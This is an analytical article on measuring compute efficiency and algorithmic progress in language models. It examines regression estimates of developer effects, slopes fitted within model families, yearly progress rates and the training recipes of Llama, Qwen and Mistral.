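| All 809 models | 0.789 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 122 models, major developers | 0.885 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 17 |
| 61 smaller models | 1.096 | 4.6, if a sign is corrected | 1.8 | 37 |
| 61 larger models | 0.467 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 10 |

The paper prints the effect for Alibaba's Qwen among the smaller models as +1.432 relative to Nvidia, while the other companies' effects in that column are all negative, from −0.448 to −2.163. If Qwen's value is right, Meta would need about 1,900 times Alibaba's compute to reach the same capability. That contradicts the regression on the smaller and larger models together, where the gap is only 2.3-fold and Qwen's effect is −0.825. If the value is missing a minus sign, the gap would be 4.6-fold, which fits the other columns well.

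Qwen is more compute-efficient than Meta in every sample, by a factor that ranges from 1.3 to 4.6. Part of this variation comes from the slope, because a developer's effect is roughly its average logit minus the slope times its average log compute. A different slope therefore shifts developers with large models relative to those with small ones, and it also changes the exponent. Microsoft's lead over Meta is nearly tenfold or more in all four samples. DeepSeek ranges from half as efficient as Meta to seven times more efficient, depending on the sample.

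Nvidia is 13 times as efficient as Meta across all 809 models, but Meta is 22,000 times as efficient as Nvidia across the 61 larger ones. The second figure is not credible. Nvidia probably has so few models in that group that its baseline rests on one or two poor results, and the low slope magnifies the gap.

The slope in the small-model half is more than twice the slope in the large-model half, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope over time, but their main regression did not allow it to change with compute. The shared gain in efficiency between the first and last periods is even less stable. It is 7.5-fold in the full sample, 2.2-fold among the major developers, and 1.7-fold and 51-fold in the two halves.

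### How much models from one company differ

Each model's ε can also be converted into compute. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for company and period. That is a spread of 0.789 × log10(41), or 1.27 logits. If a company's typical model at some level of compute scores 50%, its 10th- and 90th-percentile models at that level would score about 35% and 65%.

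This spread reflects more than luck in training. Each developer effect is fixed for the two and a half years, so if Meta improved its recipe more than the field did between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the extra improvement ends up in ε. So do differences between base and chat versions of a model, differences between general and coding models, and errors in the compute figures. Mertens and colleagues say they have too few models to let the developer effects change over time.

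The spread shows how little a small gap between companies is worth. If the remainders are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.5. Suppose Qwen and Meta each had 30 independent models in the data. The standard error of the gap between their averages would then be

0.5 × √(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.13

and the estimated gap in the full sample is also 0.13. The 1.5-fold advantage is therefore well within the noise. Microsoft's effect, at 1.4, is not.

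The researchers also divide the variation in scores among the factors. The factors overlap because the major companies also train the largest models, so each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors are added. Suppose that compute alone explained 40% of the variation, developer alone 25%, and the two together 50%. Compute's share would be 40% if added first and 25% if added second. A Shapley decomposition averages over all orders, which would give compute 32.5% and developer 17.5%.

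Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in capability, developer for 14%, and period for about 7%. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models. Among the major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45% and the remainder falls to 36%. The developer share reaches 34% in one of the two halves, as expected when the range of compute is narrower. These percentages depend on the sample as well as the technology. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, and a dataset with a narrower range of compute would give it a smaller share.

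### The frontier and the small models

Mertens and colleagues draw different conclusions for the best models and for small ones. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. The share is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. Such percentages are hard to interpret because the logit scale has no natural zero. Changes between two models are easier to interpret, and the table breaks down three of them in logits.

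| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Change implied by the scores | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.1 |

In the first column, the corrected score rises from 30.2% to 84.6% while compute grows 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOPs. The growth in compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The −1.3 for the individual models comes mostly from Llama 2 70B, which had a remainder of +0.87. GPT-4.5 had a remainder of about −0.47, so it did as well as a typical OpenAI model trained with a quarter of its compute.

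This result depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. If that estimate were ten times too high, compute would still contribute 2.1 of the 2.5 logits. The slope is a bigger concern, because the full sample consists mostly of smaller models. With the slope of 0.467 from the larger models, the same growth in compute contributes only 1.7 logits. With both corrections, it contributes 1.3, or about half. Compute would remain the largest single factor but would no longer account for the whole gain.

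In the second column, the researchers check the outside estimates by removing the 16 models that relied on them. This left 793 models and made DeepSeek V3 the top model of the last period. They conclude that compute remains dominant, but the check supports this less well than it seems to. The printed total of +2.5 is probably left over from the main table, since the four parts add up to 1.2 and the two scores imply 1.8. The column also uses the compute figure for DeepSeek V3 that apparently counts every parameter. With Epoch AI's estimate for R1 instead, compute would grow less than fivefold and contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8 logits. Most of the progress from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 would then come from better recipes.

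For the third column, Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that reaches a corrected score of 15%. In early 2023 this was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOPs, and by the end it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4. The required compute fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally. Including small developers, it fell 8,000-fold.

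Part of this fall comes from how compute is counted. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as its teacher. Its compute figure of 10^21.4 FLOP is six times four billion parameters times 94 billion tokens, so it covers only the retraining and leaves out the compute that produced the larger model. This makes both Minitron and Nvidia, which is at the bottom of the developer table, look more efficient than they are. The same applies to any small model that learned from a bigger one's output. Such distillation can save several times the compute over a broad range of tasks, according to a low-confidence estimate in Epoch AI's essay.

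No other research group appears to have published a reply to the paper. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview with Thompson from the researchers' own group, repeats the findings. Epoch AI's essay doesn't discuss the paper, but it considers whether companies with a tenth of the compute can keep up with the frontier through greater efficiency. Its author thinks they probably can't, because rich companies can copy good ideas as easily as poor companies can, and distillation narrows the gap without closing it. Mertens and colleagues similarly think that no company is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute.

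### The same regression on competition mathematics

Scores on one benchmark can't show whether a company trains better models or its models just suit that benchmark. Mertens and colleagues chose MMLU-Pro because it has the most comparable scores across sources, then repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5 with 785 models. Compute was again the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell from 75% in the first period to 73% in the last, instead of rising from 77% to 88% as it did on MMLU-Pro. Developer effects mattered somewhat more.

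The efficiency figures changed much more. The gain from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models, after allowing for company and period, rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers aimed for mathematics specifically, and Zhang and colleagues' moving ceiling on the same benchmark also suggests this. Distillation would have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's comparison, training Qwen2.5 models on DeepSeek-R1's output was equivalent to using several times more pretraining compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH.

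Estimates of compute efficiency depend on the test even when they use loss on unseen text instead of multiple-choice scores. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the startup can match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model on private code with 48 times less compute, and on mathematics with 127 times less.

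## From family slopes to a yearly rate of algorithmic progress

Mertens and colleagues' regression yields a rate of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. They find a shared gain of 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is 3.5-fold a year. The same calculation gives 1.6-fold a year for the major developers, and 1.4-fold and 11-fold for the two halves of that group, so the estimate is shaky. Ho and colleagues estimate the same quantity by measuring how capability rises with compute within model families, then attributing to algorithms any growth that the extra compute can't explain.

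### A capability scale fitted without compute

The capability score is the θ of the item response formula given earlier, estimated for 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or FLOP counts. It chooses the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that minimise the squared error plus a small penalty on extreme values. The fit excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to link one benchmark to another.

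The score leaves out compute. If the researchers had built it to rise smoothly with compute, a regression of score on compute would mostly return their own assumption.

On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. The models that set a new record at release have gained 0.55 units a year since 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A single number describes most models well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predicted scores account for 81% of the variation on average. Claude models are one exception, doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

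The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units and is updated regularly. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit of the original scale equals roughly 24 to 29 points, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores rose 16 points from GPT-5 to Astra in about 13 months, or 0.5 to 0.6 original units a year, similar to the earlier pace.

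A rising index alone does not give a rate of algorithmic progress, because calculating the rate also requires the models' training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names uncertain compute figures for models since 2024 as the main weakness of the existing data.

### Step one: the slope inside a family

The model that connects capability to compute is the family line from earlier sections:

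C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score and F the training compute in FLOPs. Ho and colleagues call b algorithmic quality.

The paper estimates k only within families. Across the whole field, compute and recipes improved together, so fitting one line through all models would attribute to compute gains that came from better recipes. Three families, all Meta's, had enough undistilled models with usable compute figures. The paper counts four models in each.

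| Family | Slope k | Gain from ten times the compute | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7 to 50) |

The slope for Llama 3.1 is well below the other two, and Ho and colleagues can't explain why. Training a family's small models on the output of its largest one would flatten the slope, but as far as they know, Meta did not distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models this way. They trust this slope less than the others but keep it because they have no strong reason to drop it.

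Noise alone could explain the difference. In Ruan and colleagues' fit, the 95% interval for the slope of the four original Llama models extended about 45% either side of the estimate. That fit used a different capability score, but four points constrain a line no better here. The intervals in the table omit this uncertainty because they reflect only the scatter of b over time and treat each k as exact.

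### Step two: the intercept and its growth

With one k for everyone, each model gets its own intercept:

b = C − k × ln(F)

GPT-5 and Grok 4 show how this works. GPT-5 scores 0.14 higher (2.65 against 2.51) and took about a fifth of the compute. With the average slope of 0.168, its intercept is higher by

0.14 + 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.41

and the compute multiplier is e^(0.41/0.168), or about 11. A fivefold difference comes from the compute and a further 2.3-fold from the better score. The two models came out about a month apart. Anyone who read the fivefold difference alone as a monthly rate of progress would get 5^12 a year, or some 240 million, as Ho and colleagues point out. A gap between two companies' models says little about the speed of the field, so the researchers fit a trend to many models.

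They take the undistilled models that were at the frontier of capability when they came out and find that b rises by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute needed is therefore

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A developer with a fixed compute budget would gain about 0.3 units a year from better recipes alone, slightly more than half of the 0.55 units a year by which the frontier advances.

Some of that 0.3 may not be progress in training. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and b includes the benefit of the compute these models use while answering.

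Tuning models to the tests would also raise b. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing capability on recent benchmarks that leading companies report with capability on recent ones they don't. Capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant, but at a slope of 0.168 it would equal a doubling of compute, so the test can't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

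### Why the slope counts twice

A lower slope k raises the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, e^(Δb/k), in two ways. First, it divides Δb, the yearly rise in b, by a smaller number. If Δb is fixed at 0.3, the factor is 4.5 at k = 0.20 and 12 at k = 0.12. Second, it increases Δb, because b is calculated from k. With a lower slope, less of the frontier's growth is attributed to compute and more to algorithms.

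Let G be the yearly growth in frontier capability and g the yearly growth in the natural log of frontier compute. The family line then implies

G = k × g + Δb

Δb = G − k × g

ln(yearly factor) = Δb / k = G / k − g

G is 0.55. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) bases g on an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so g = ln(4.5) = 1.5. These values give Δb = 0.297 at the average slope, exactly the published value, and come close to the published rates for each family.

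| Slope from | k | Yearly factor if b always rises by 0.3 | Yearly factor from G / k − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 12 | 22 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| All models together | 0.22 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

A slope 10% below the average changes a factor of 6 to 8.4, and a slope 10% above it changes the factor to 4.4. No four-model family gives a slope estimate accurate to within 10%. The range that Ho and colleagues report, a factor of 1 to 50 per year, extends from the bottom of the Llama 2 interval to the top of the Llama 3.1 interval.

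One slope may also not fit all the models because the Llama and Llama 2 models each took less than 10^24 FLOPs to train, while the largest models in the paper's data took several times 10^26. Most of the frontier models also come from other companies. Mertens and colleagues found a much lower slope among larger models than among smaller ones. If the same were true on the capability scale, and the slope at the frontier were 0.126 instead of 0.168, the yearly factor would be 17. The paper has too little data to test whether the slope is lower at the frontier, and it assumes that a better recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

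### The frontier of algorithmic quality

The most capable models do not always have the highest b, so Ho and colleagues ran a second calculation on the models that held the record for b when they were released. Progress on this measure is faster, at about 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold. The rate is 8-fold using Llama's family slope, 4-fold using Llama 2's and 30-fold using Llama 3.1's.

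The first figure describes the companies pushing capability forward, and the second describes the most compute-efficient recipe anyone has shown. The second is more sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. If an outside estimate puts a model's compute ten times too low, its b rises by 0.39, more than a year of progress, and a series of records selects for such models. An overestimate only removes a model from the record list. This asymmetry may explain some of the gap between 6 and 9.

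Distilled models cause a similar distortion, so Ho and colleagues dropped them from the main analysis. As with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, F leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which makes b look too high. Large amounts of synthetic training text have the same effect. The exclusion can't be complete because companies often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues think even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

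Putting the distilled models back made little difference. It added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with a slope of 0.15, and lowered the average slope to 0.1625. The paper gives the resulting rate as about 5-fold a year, although its rounded inputs (0.3 and 0.1625) imply slightly more than 6-fold.

### Rates that do not need family slopes

The paper's appendix has three checks that don't use the Llama slopes. The first estimates k by fitting a line through every model with a compute estimate, which gives k = 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24) and a rate of 2.7-fold a year at the capability frontier. The interval is much narrower because the fit uses far more models, but the estimate is biased because later models have both more compute and better recipes. This makes the line too steep and the rate too low.

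The same bias may affect Epoch AI's newer index. Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's work a slope of about 6.5 index points per e-fold increase in compute. Dividing that by 24 to 29 index points per unit gives a k of 0.22 to 0.27, which is closer to the pooled line's k than to those of the Llama families.

The second check is a regression of capability on log compute and release date. It gives a 20-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability (95% interval 7 to 40), with capability rising 0.37 units a year at fixed compute. These estimates imply a slope of about 0.12, the same as Llama 3.1's. Compute and date rise together, so the regression can't separate their contributions reliably. Pooling all models gives either the lowest rate in the paper or one of the highest, depending on whether the regression includes release date.

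In the third check, the researchers look for models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute. They sort models into bands 0.3 units wide and fit a line through the successive compute records in each band. The estimated yearly fall in compute ranges from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The bands are wide for this purpose. At a slope of 0.168, a model at the bottom of a band needs only a sixth of the compute of a model at the top with the same recipe, a difference equal to a year of progress on the main estimate. If later models that use less compute tend to sit near the bottom of their band, the method overstates progress. The researchers consider this check less reliable.

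A reverse analysis measures how much capability rose among models with about the same compute. The median increase was 0.4 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6, compared with 0.3 in the main analysis.

### What other estimates hold fixed

A rate of algorithmic progress measures how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same result, and estimates differ partly because they hold different results fixed. Anson Ho also led *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and holds fixed how well a model predicts text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a line through the models from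 2023 to 2025 that were the most compute-efficient for their capability.

Tadepalli combines four published rates, giving half the weight to the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA. Ho's latest figure, a best guess in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, covers all training compute, including post-training.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute (published range) | Held fixed |
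|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× (1.5 to 7.5) | Mostly a GPQA score, counting compute for running the model |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× (1.5 to 64) | Quality of text prediction |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5× | MMLU-Pro score and developer |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× (2 to 37) | Length of software task |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1 to 50) | Capability score, models at the frontier |
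| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 10× (2 to 50) | Capability in general |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Capability level, most efficient models |

Estimates of algorithmic progress that hold text prediction fixed are low. Besides the 2024 paper, Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Post-training, data chosen to resemble the tests, and longer reasoning can all raise benchmark scores without improving the prediction of ordinary text, so a higher rate on benchmarks is plausible and not simply a sign of error.

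The 2024 paper's equation gives every company the same algorithmic quality at any one time, a weakness that bears directly on model families. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could greatly bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues avoid the problem by including developer effects. In principle, these effects also lower the estimated rate, because when the field shifts towards companies with better recipes, the gain counts as a developer effect and not as shared progress.

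Scher's figure is high for the opposite reason. He measures catch-up, the fall in compute needed to reach a level that another model has already reached. Companies that catch up can use published methods and train on the output of stronger models. His period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, whereas the 2024 paper's period ends before it. The rate measures how quickly a latecomer's compute needs fall, but it would overstate how far the leading company can get with a fixed amount of compute.

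The pooled estimate of 2.5-fold a year is weak evidence against the higher figures. Only two of its four components concern the compute for training language models, and a third comes from image recognition. One of the two language-model components counts only the gains that do not depend on scale, which total about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. Without that component, the pooled estimate is about 3-fold a year.

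Agreement between rates can also mislead. A 2026 forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three figures that imply halving times of 8 months (Epoch AI's rate for training compute), 6 months (a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) and 7½ months (a rate inferred from the prices companies charge for running open models). The first and third measure different kinds of compute, so their closeness doesn't confirm either.

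Ho's guess of 10-fold is higher than most of the formal estimates. He supports a rate of at least several-fold a year by comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. gpt-oss-20b took as much training compute and does far better on MMLU, which suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls 2- to 5-fold a year. But he also sees a reason to doubt 10-fold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, and at that rate the later recipe would have to be about a million times as efficient. Comparing their architectures by eye doesn't suggest a gain that large, so he thinks much of the difference probably comes from better data and from innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

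The range matters for policy because some proposals would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of FLOPs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published rates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall 27-fold at the lower rate and 216,000-fold at the higher one. A limit that would hold for several years at the lower rate would be obsolete within months at the higher one.

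### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) measures efficiency in parameters instead of FLOPs. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform as well. Effective size is the parameter counterpart of reference-equivalent compute. The paper reports that the highest density among open models doubles roughly every three to three and a half months, which is at least a tenfold increase per year.

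That rate is not comparable with the others, because density does not depend on how long a model trains. By the conversion given earlier, Mistral 7B matches a Llama 2 model of about 39 billion parameters on GSM8K with chain of thought, so its density relative to Llama 2 is 5.4. The density is the same whether Mistral trained the model on 2 trillion tokens or 8 trillion, but the compute multiplier would be 5.4 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

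Developers have come to train small models on far more tokens, from 2 trillion for Llama 2 7B to 36 trillion for Qwen3-8B. This makes sense because a small model is cheaper to run for as long as people use it. The resulting improvement counts as an efficiency gain when measured by density, even if it took eighteen times as many training tokens.

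## What the published recipes of Llama, Qwen and Mistral explain

Training a small model on more tokens raises its capability relative to its size, but a fit against training compute already accounts for those tokens, so only the remaining gain counts as efficiency. The developers' technical reports show how large that gain is for particular models and what could have produced it, although Mistral discloses much less than Meta or Alibaba.

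### Comparable models on one test

Two laboratories can report different scores for the same model on the same test. *Ministral 3* (Mistral, 2026) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) both give results from each laboratory's own tests of three Qwen3 base models and two models from Google's Gemma 3 family on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, with five examples in the prompt. Mistral's scores are 3.1 to 5.9 points higher. In Alibaba's tests, Qwen3 14B scored 3.7 points higher than Qwen3 8B and used 1.75 times the training compute. At that rate, a three-point difference in testing can look like a 1.6-fold difference in efficiency.

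The table below therefore takes MMLU scores from only two sources, the Open LLM Leaderboard (as Ruan and colleagues collected them) and Alibaba's own tests. Llama 3 8B scores 66.5% in the first and 66.6% in the second. One shared model is weak evidence that the two sources agree in general, so the calculations that follow compare models within one source wherever possible.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | 6ND compute (FLOPs) | MMLU (%) | Tested by |
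|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 2 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43.8 | Leaderboard |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 2 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 69.8 | Leaderboard |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 66.5 / 66.6 | Both |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79.2 | Leaderboard |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15 | 3.6 × 10^25 | – | Neither |
| Qwen2 72B | 72 | 7 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 84.2 | Alibaba |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 18 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 74.2 | Alibaba |
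| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 | 18 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 86.1 | Alibaba |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 36 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 76.9 | Alibaba |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 36 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 81.1 | Alibaba |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3 | 36 | 6.5 × 10^23 | 81.4 | Alibaba |
| Mistral 7B | 7.3 | undisclosed | unknown | 64.2 | Leaderboard |
| Mixtral 8x7B | about 13 | undisclosed | unknown | 71.9 | Leaderboard |

The two Mistral rows cannot be included in any fit against compute. If Mistral 7B's recipe was exactly as efficient as Meta's for Llama 3, the model would have needed about 11 trillion training tokens to reach its score, and nobody outside the company knows whether it was trained on that many.

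### One pair in full

Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B have the same number of parameters. Alibaba tested both on MMLU, and they scored 66.6% and 76.9%. Corrected for guessing, these scores become 0.555 and 0.692. Their logits are 0.22 and 0.81, a gap of 0.59.

The next step needs a slope. Between its 8B and 70B models, Llama 3 gains 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute. Qwen3 gains 0.77 between 8B and 32B. With a slope of 0.78, the calculation is

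gain from more tokens = 0.78 × log10(36 / 15) = 0.30

remainder = 0.59 − 0.30 = 0.29

multiplier = 10^(0.29 / 0.78) ≈ 2.4

The extra tokens alone would have raised Llama 3 8B from 66.6% to about 72%, and the recipe accounts for the other five points, so compute explains about half of the gap in scores. However, both slopes come from changes in model size, while these two models differ in training tokens. The multiplier is 4 if a tenfold increase in tokens raises the score by only 0.6, and 1.6 if the increase is 1.0.

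On MATH, the same two models score 20.5% and 60.8%. Qwen2.5 gains only about 0.5 logits per tenfold increase in compute on this test, so the remaining gap converts to a compute multiplier of more than a thousand. This means that Alibaba's training data taught competition mathematics in a way that more of Meta's data would hardly have done at any scale. The multiplier therefore can't be a sensible estimate of how much compute Meta would have needed.

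By contrast, the extra training tokens are enough to explain Meta's gains from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B on MMLU and HumanEval. Llama 3 70B was trained on 7.5 times as many tokens, and the MMLU score rose from 69.8% to 79.2%, compared with the 81% predicted by the slope of 0.78. On HumanEval, Llama 2's own slope predicts a rise from 29.9% to 52.0%, and Llama 3 70B scored 52.4%. Meta surely changed more than the token count between the two generations. If the slope were lower for tokens than for model size, there would again be room for some improvement in the recipe.

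### Fewer parameters, more tokens

Alibaba says that its Qwen3 models perform about as well as Qwen2.5 models with roughly twice as many parameters. Alibaba also doubled the training tokens from 18 to 36 trillion, so the paired models used roughly equal compute. The next table uses Alibaba's pairings. The compute ratio is the Qwen3 model's 6ND divided by the Qwen2.5 model's, and each score pair lists Qwen3 first.

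| Qwen3 / Qwen2.5 | Compute ratio | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B / 3B | 1.13 | 62.6 / 65.6 | 36.8 / 34.6 | 43.5 / 42.6 |
| 4B / 7B | 1.14 | 73.0 / 74.2 | 50.6 / 45.0 | 54.1 / 49.8 |
| 8B / 14B | 1.14 | 76.9 / 79.7 | 56.7 / 51.2 | 60.8 / 55.6 |
| 14B / 32B | 0.88 | 81.1 / 83.3 | 61.0 / 55.1 | 62.0 / 57.7 |
| 32B / 72B | 0.89 | 83.6 / 86.1 | 65.5 / 58.1 | 61.6 / 62.1 |

In every pair, Qwen3 scores lower than Qwen2.5 on MMLU and higher on MMLU-Pro. By interpolation between the Qwen2.5 sizes, Qwen2.5 would need 0.6 times the training compute of Qwen3 8B to match it on MMLU and about 3 times to match it on MMLU-Pro. Whether Alibaba's recipe improved between the two generations therefore depends on the test.

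A likely reason is that scores on the two tests improve with different uses of compute. MMLU relies on recalled facts, and a model with half the parameters can store fewer of them. On MMLU-Pro, Alibaba had the models write out their reasoning, and roughly the last 5 trillion Qwen3 tokens contained a larger share of science, code and synthetic text. In the random-effects framework described earlier, tokens also mattered most for mathematics and size for common sense. A fit against total compute counts all FLOPs equally, so a shift from parameters to tokens shows up as a change in efficiency.

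### Filtering and mixing the data

The clearest published evidence on data quality comes from *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Alibaba increased its training set from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 to 7 trillion for Qwen2. Relaxing the quality threshold gave 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on this larger set was not significantly better. By the 6ND count, it used 1.7 times the compute, which at the slope above should have added about three points on MMLU for a model scoring in the mid-70s. The strict filter therefore improved compute efficiency about 1.7-fold, but this estimate is rough because the report does not give the test model's size or scores.

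The released models fit the same account. Qwen2 72B was trained on 2.3 times as many tokens as Qwen1.5 72B, which predicts a gain of 0.29 logits on MMLU. The actual gain was 0.49 logits, from 77.2% on the leaderboard to 84.2% in Alibaba's own test. The better filter and the additional code and mathematics that Alibaba collected may each explain part of the excess.

For Qwen3, Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for qualities such as educational value and subject, then used experiments on small models to choose the mixture text by text. The labelling and experiments used compute that 6ND leaves out, though probably little compared with the main training runs.

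Alibaba publishes the number of tokens and languages in its training data, but Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired that data. Outsiders know much more about the amount of text than about its content, so a regression can include the token count but leaves the effect of the content in the residual.

### Architecture and active parameters

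Architecture explains little of the difference in compute efficiency between dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The Qwen2 models, Qwen3's dense models and Mistral's Ministral 3 models have the same main components: grouped-query attention (a variant of attention that needs less compute), rotary position embeddings, the SwiGLU activation function and RMSNorm.

Alibaba trained Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active on each token, on the same data as the dense Qwen3 14B. The two models score 81.4% and 81.1% on MMLU. Based on active parameters, the mixture model took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs to train and the dense model took 3.0 × 10^24, so the mixture model was 4.7 times as efficient. Mistakenly counting all 30 billion parameters raises its compute tenfold, to 6.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, and makes it look less than half as efficient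 as the dense model. The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 appears to contain the same error.

Ruan and colleagues' data list Mixtral with its full 45 billion parameters, so this mistake is easy to make. Mixtral has eight sets of feed-forward layers, the largest part of the network, but uses only two of them on each token. Mistral 7B has one set and 7.3 billion parameters in total. Comparing the two models gives about 5.4 billion parameters for each set and 1.9 billion for everything else, so Mixtral uses about 13 billion on each token. If Mistral published the number of training tokens, multiplying it by 45 billion would overstate Mixtral's training compute 3.5-fold.

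A model's listed token count can also understate its training compute. Alibaba made Qwen2 57B-A14B by expanding the trained Qwen2 7B and training the result on another 4.5 trillion tokens. This used 3.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, on top of the 2.9 × 10^23 used to train the 7B model. A fit that uses only the listed 4.5 trillion tokens leaves out more than 40% of the total compute.

### Post-training, before and after the base model

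Base models from Alibaba and Mistral may already have some of the benefit that chat models get from post-training, so comparing only base models may not keep that benefit out of the remainder. Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2 and earlier Qwen models. Mistral found that its small base models scored better when they learned from a post-trained teacher than from one that had only been pretrained.

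Post-training can raise or lower the scores of chat models included in a fit. In Ruan and colleagues' data, instruction tuning lowers Mistral 7B's MMLU score from 64.2% to 55.4% and raises its HumanEval score from 27.4% to 35.4%. The MMLU drop is equivalent to cutting training compute by three quarters. Llama 2 70B also loses about six points on MMLU in its chat version, while Llama 2 7B gains three.

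Post-training compute is usually small enough to ignore in such data. Mertens and colleagues got the same regression results with and without fine-tuning tokens for the models whose developers disclosed both counts. That check leaves out reasoning models, where a little extra training can have a large effect. Alibaba raised the largest Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME from 70.1% to 85.1% with 170 steps of reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems. Token counts barely reflect such a gain, so a fit would credit all of it to efficiency.

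### Phi and the cost of synthetic text

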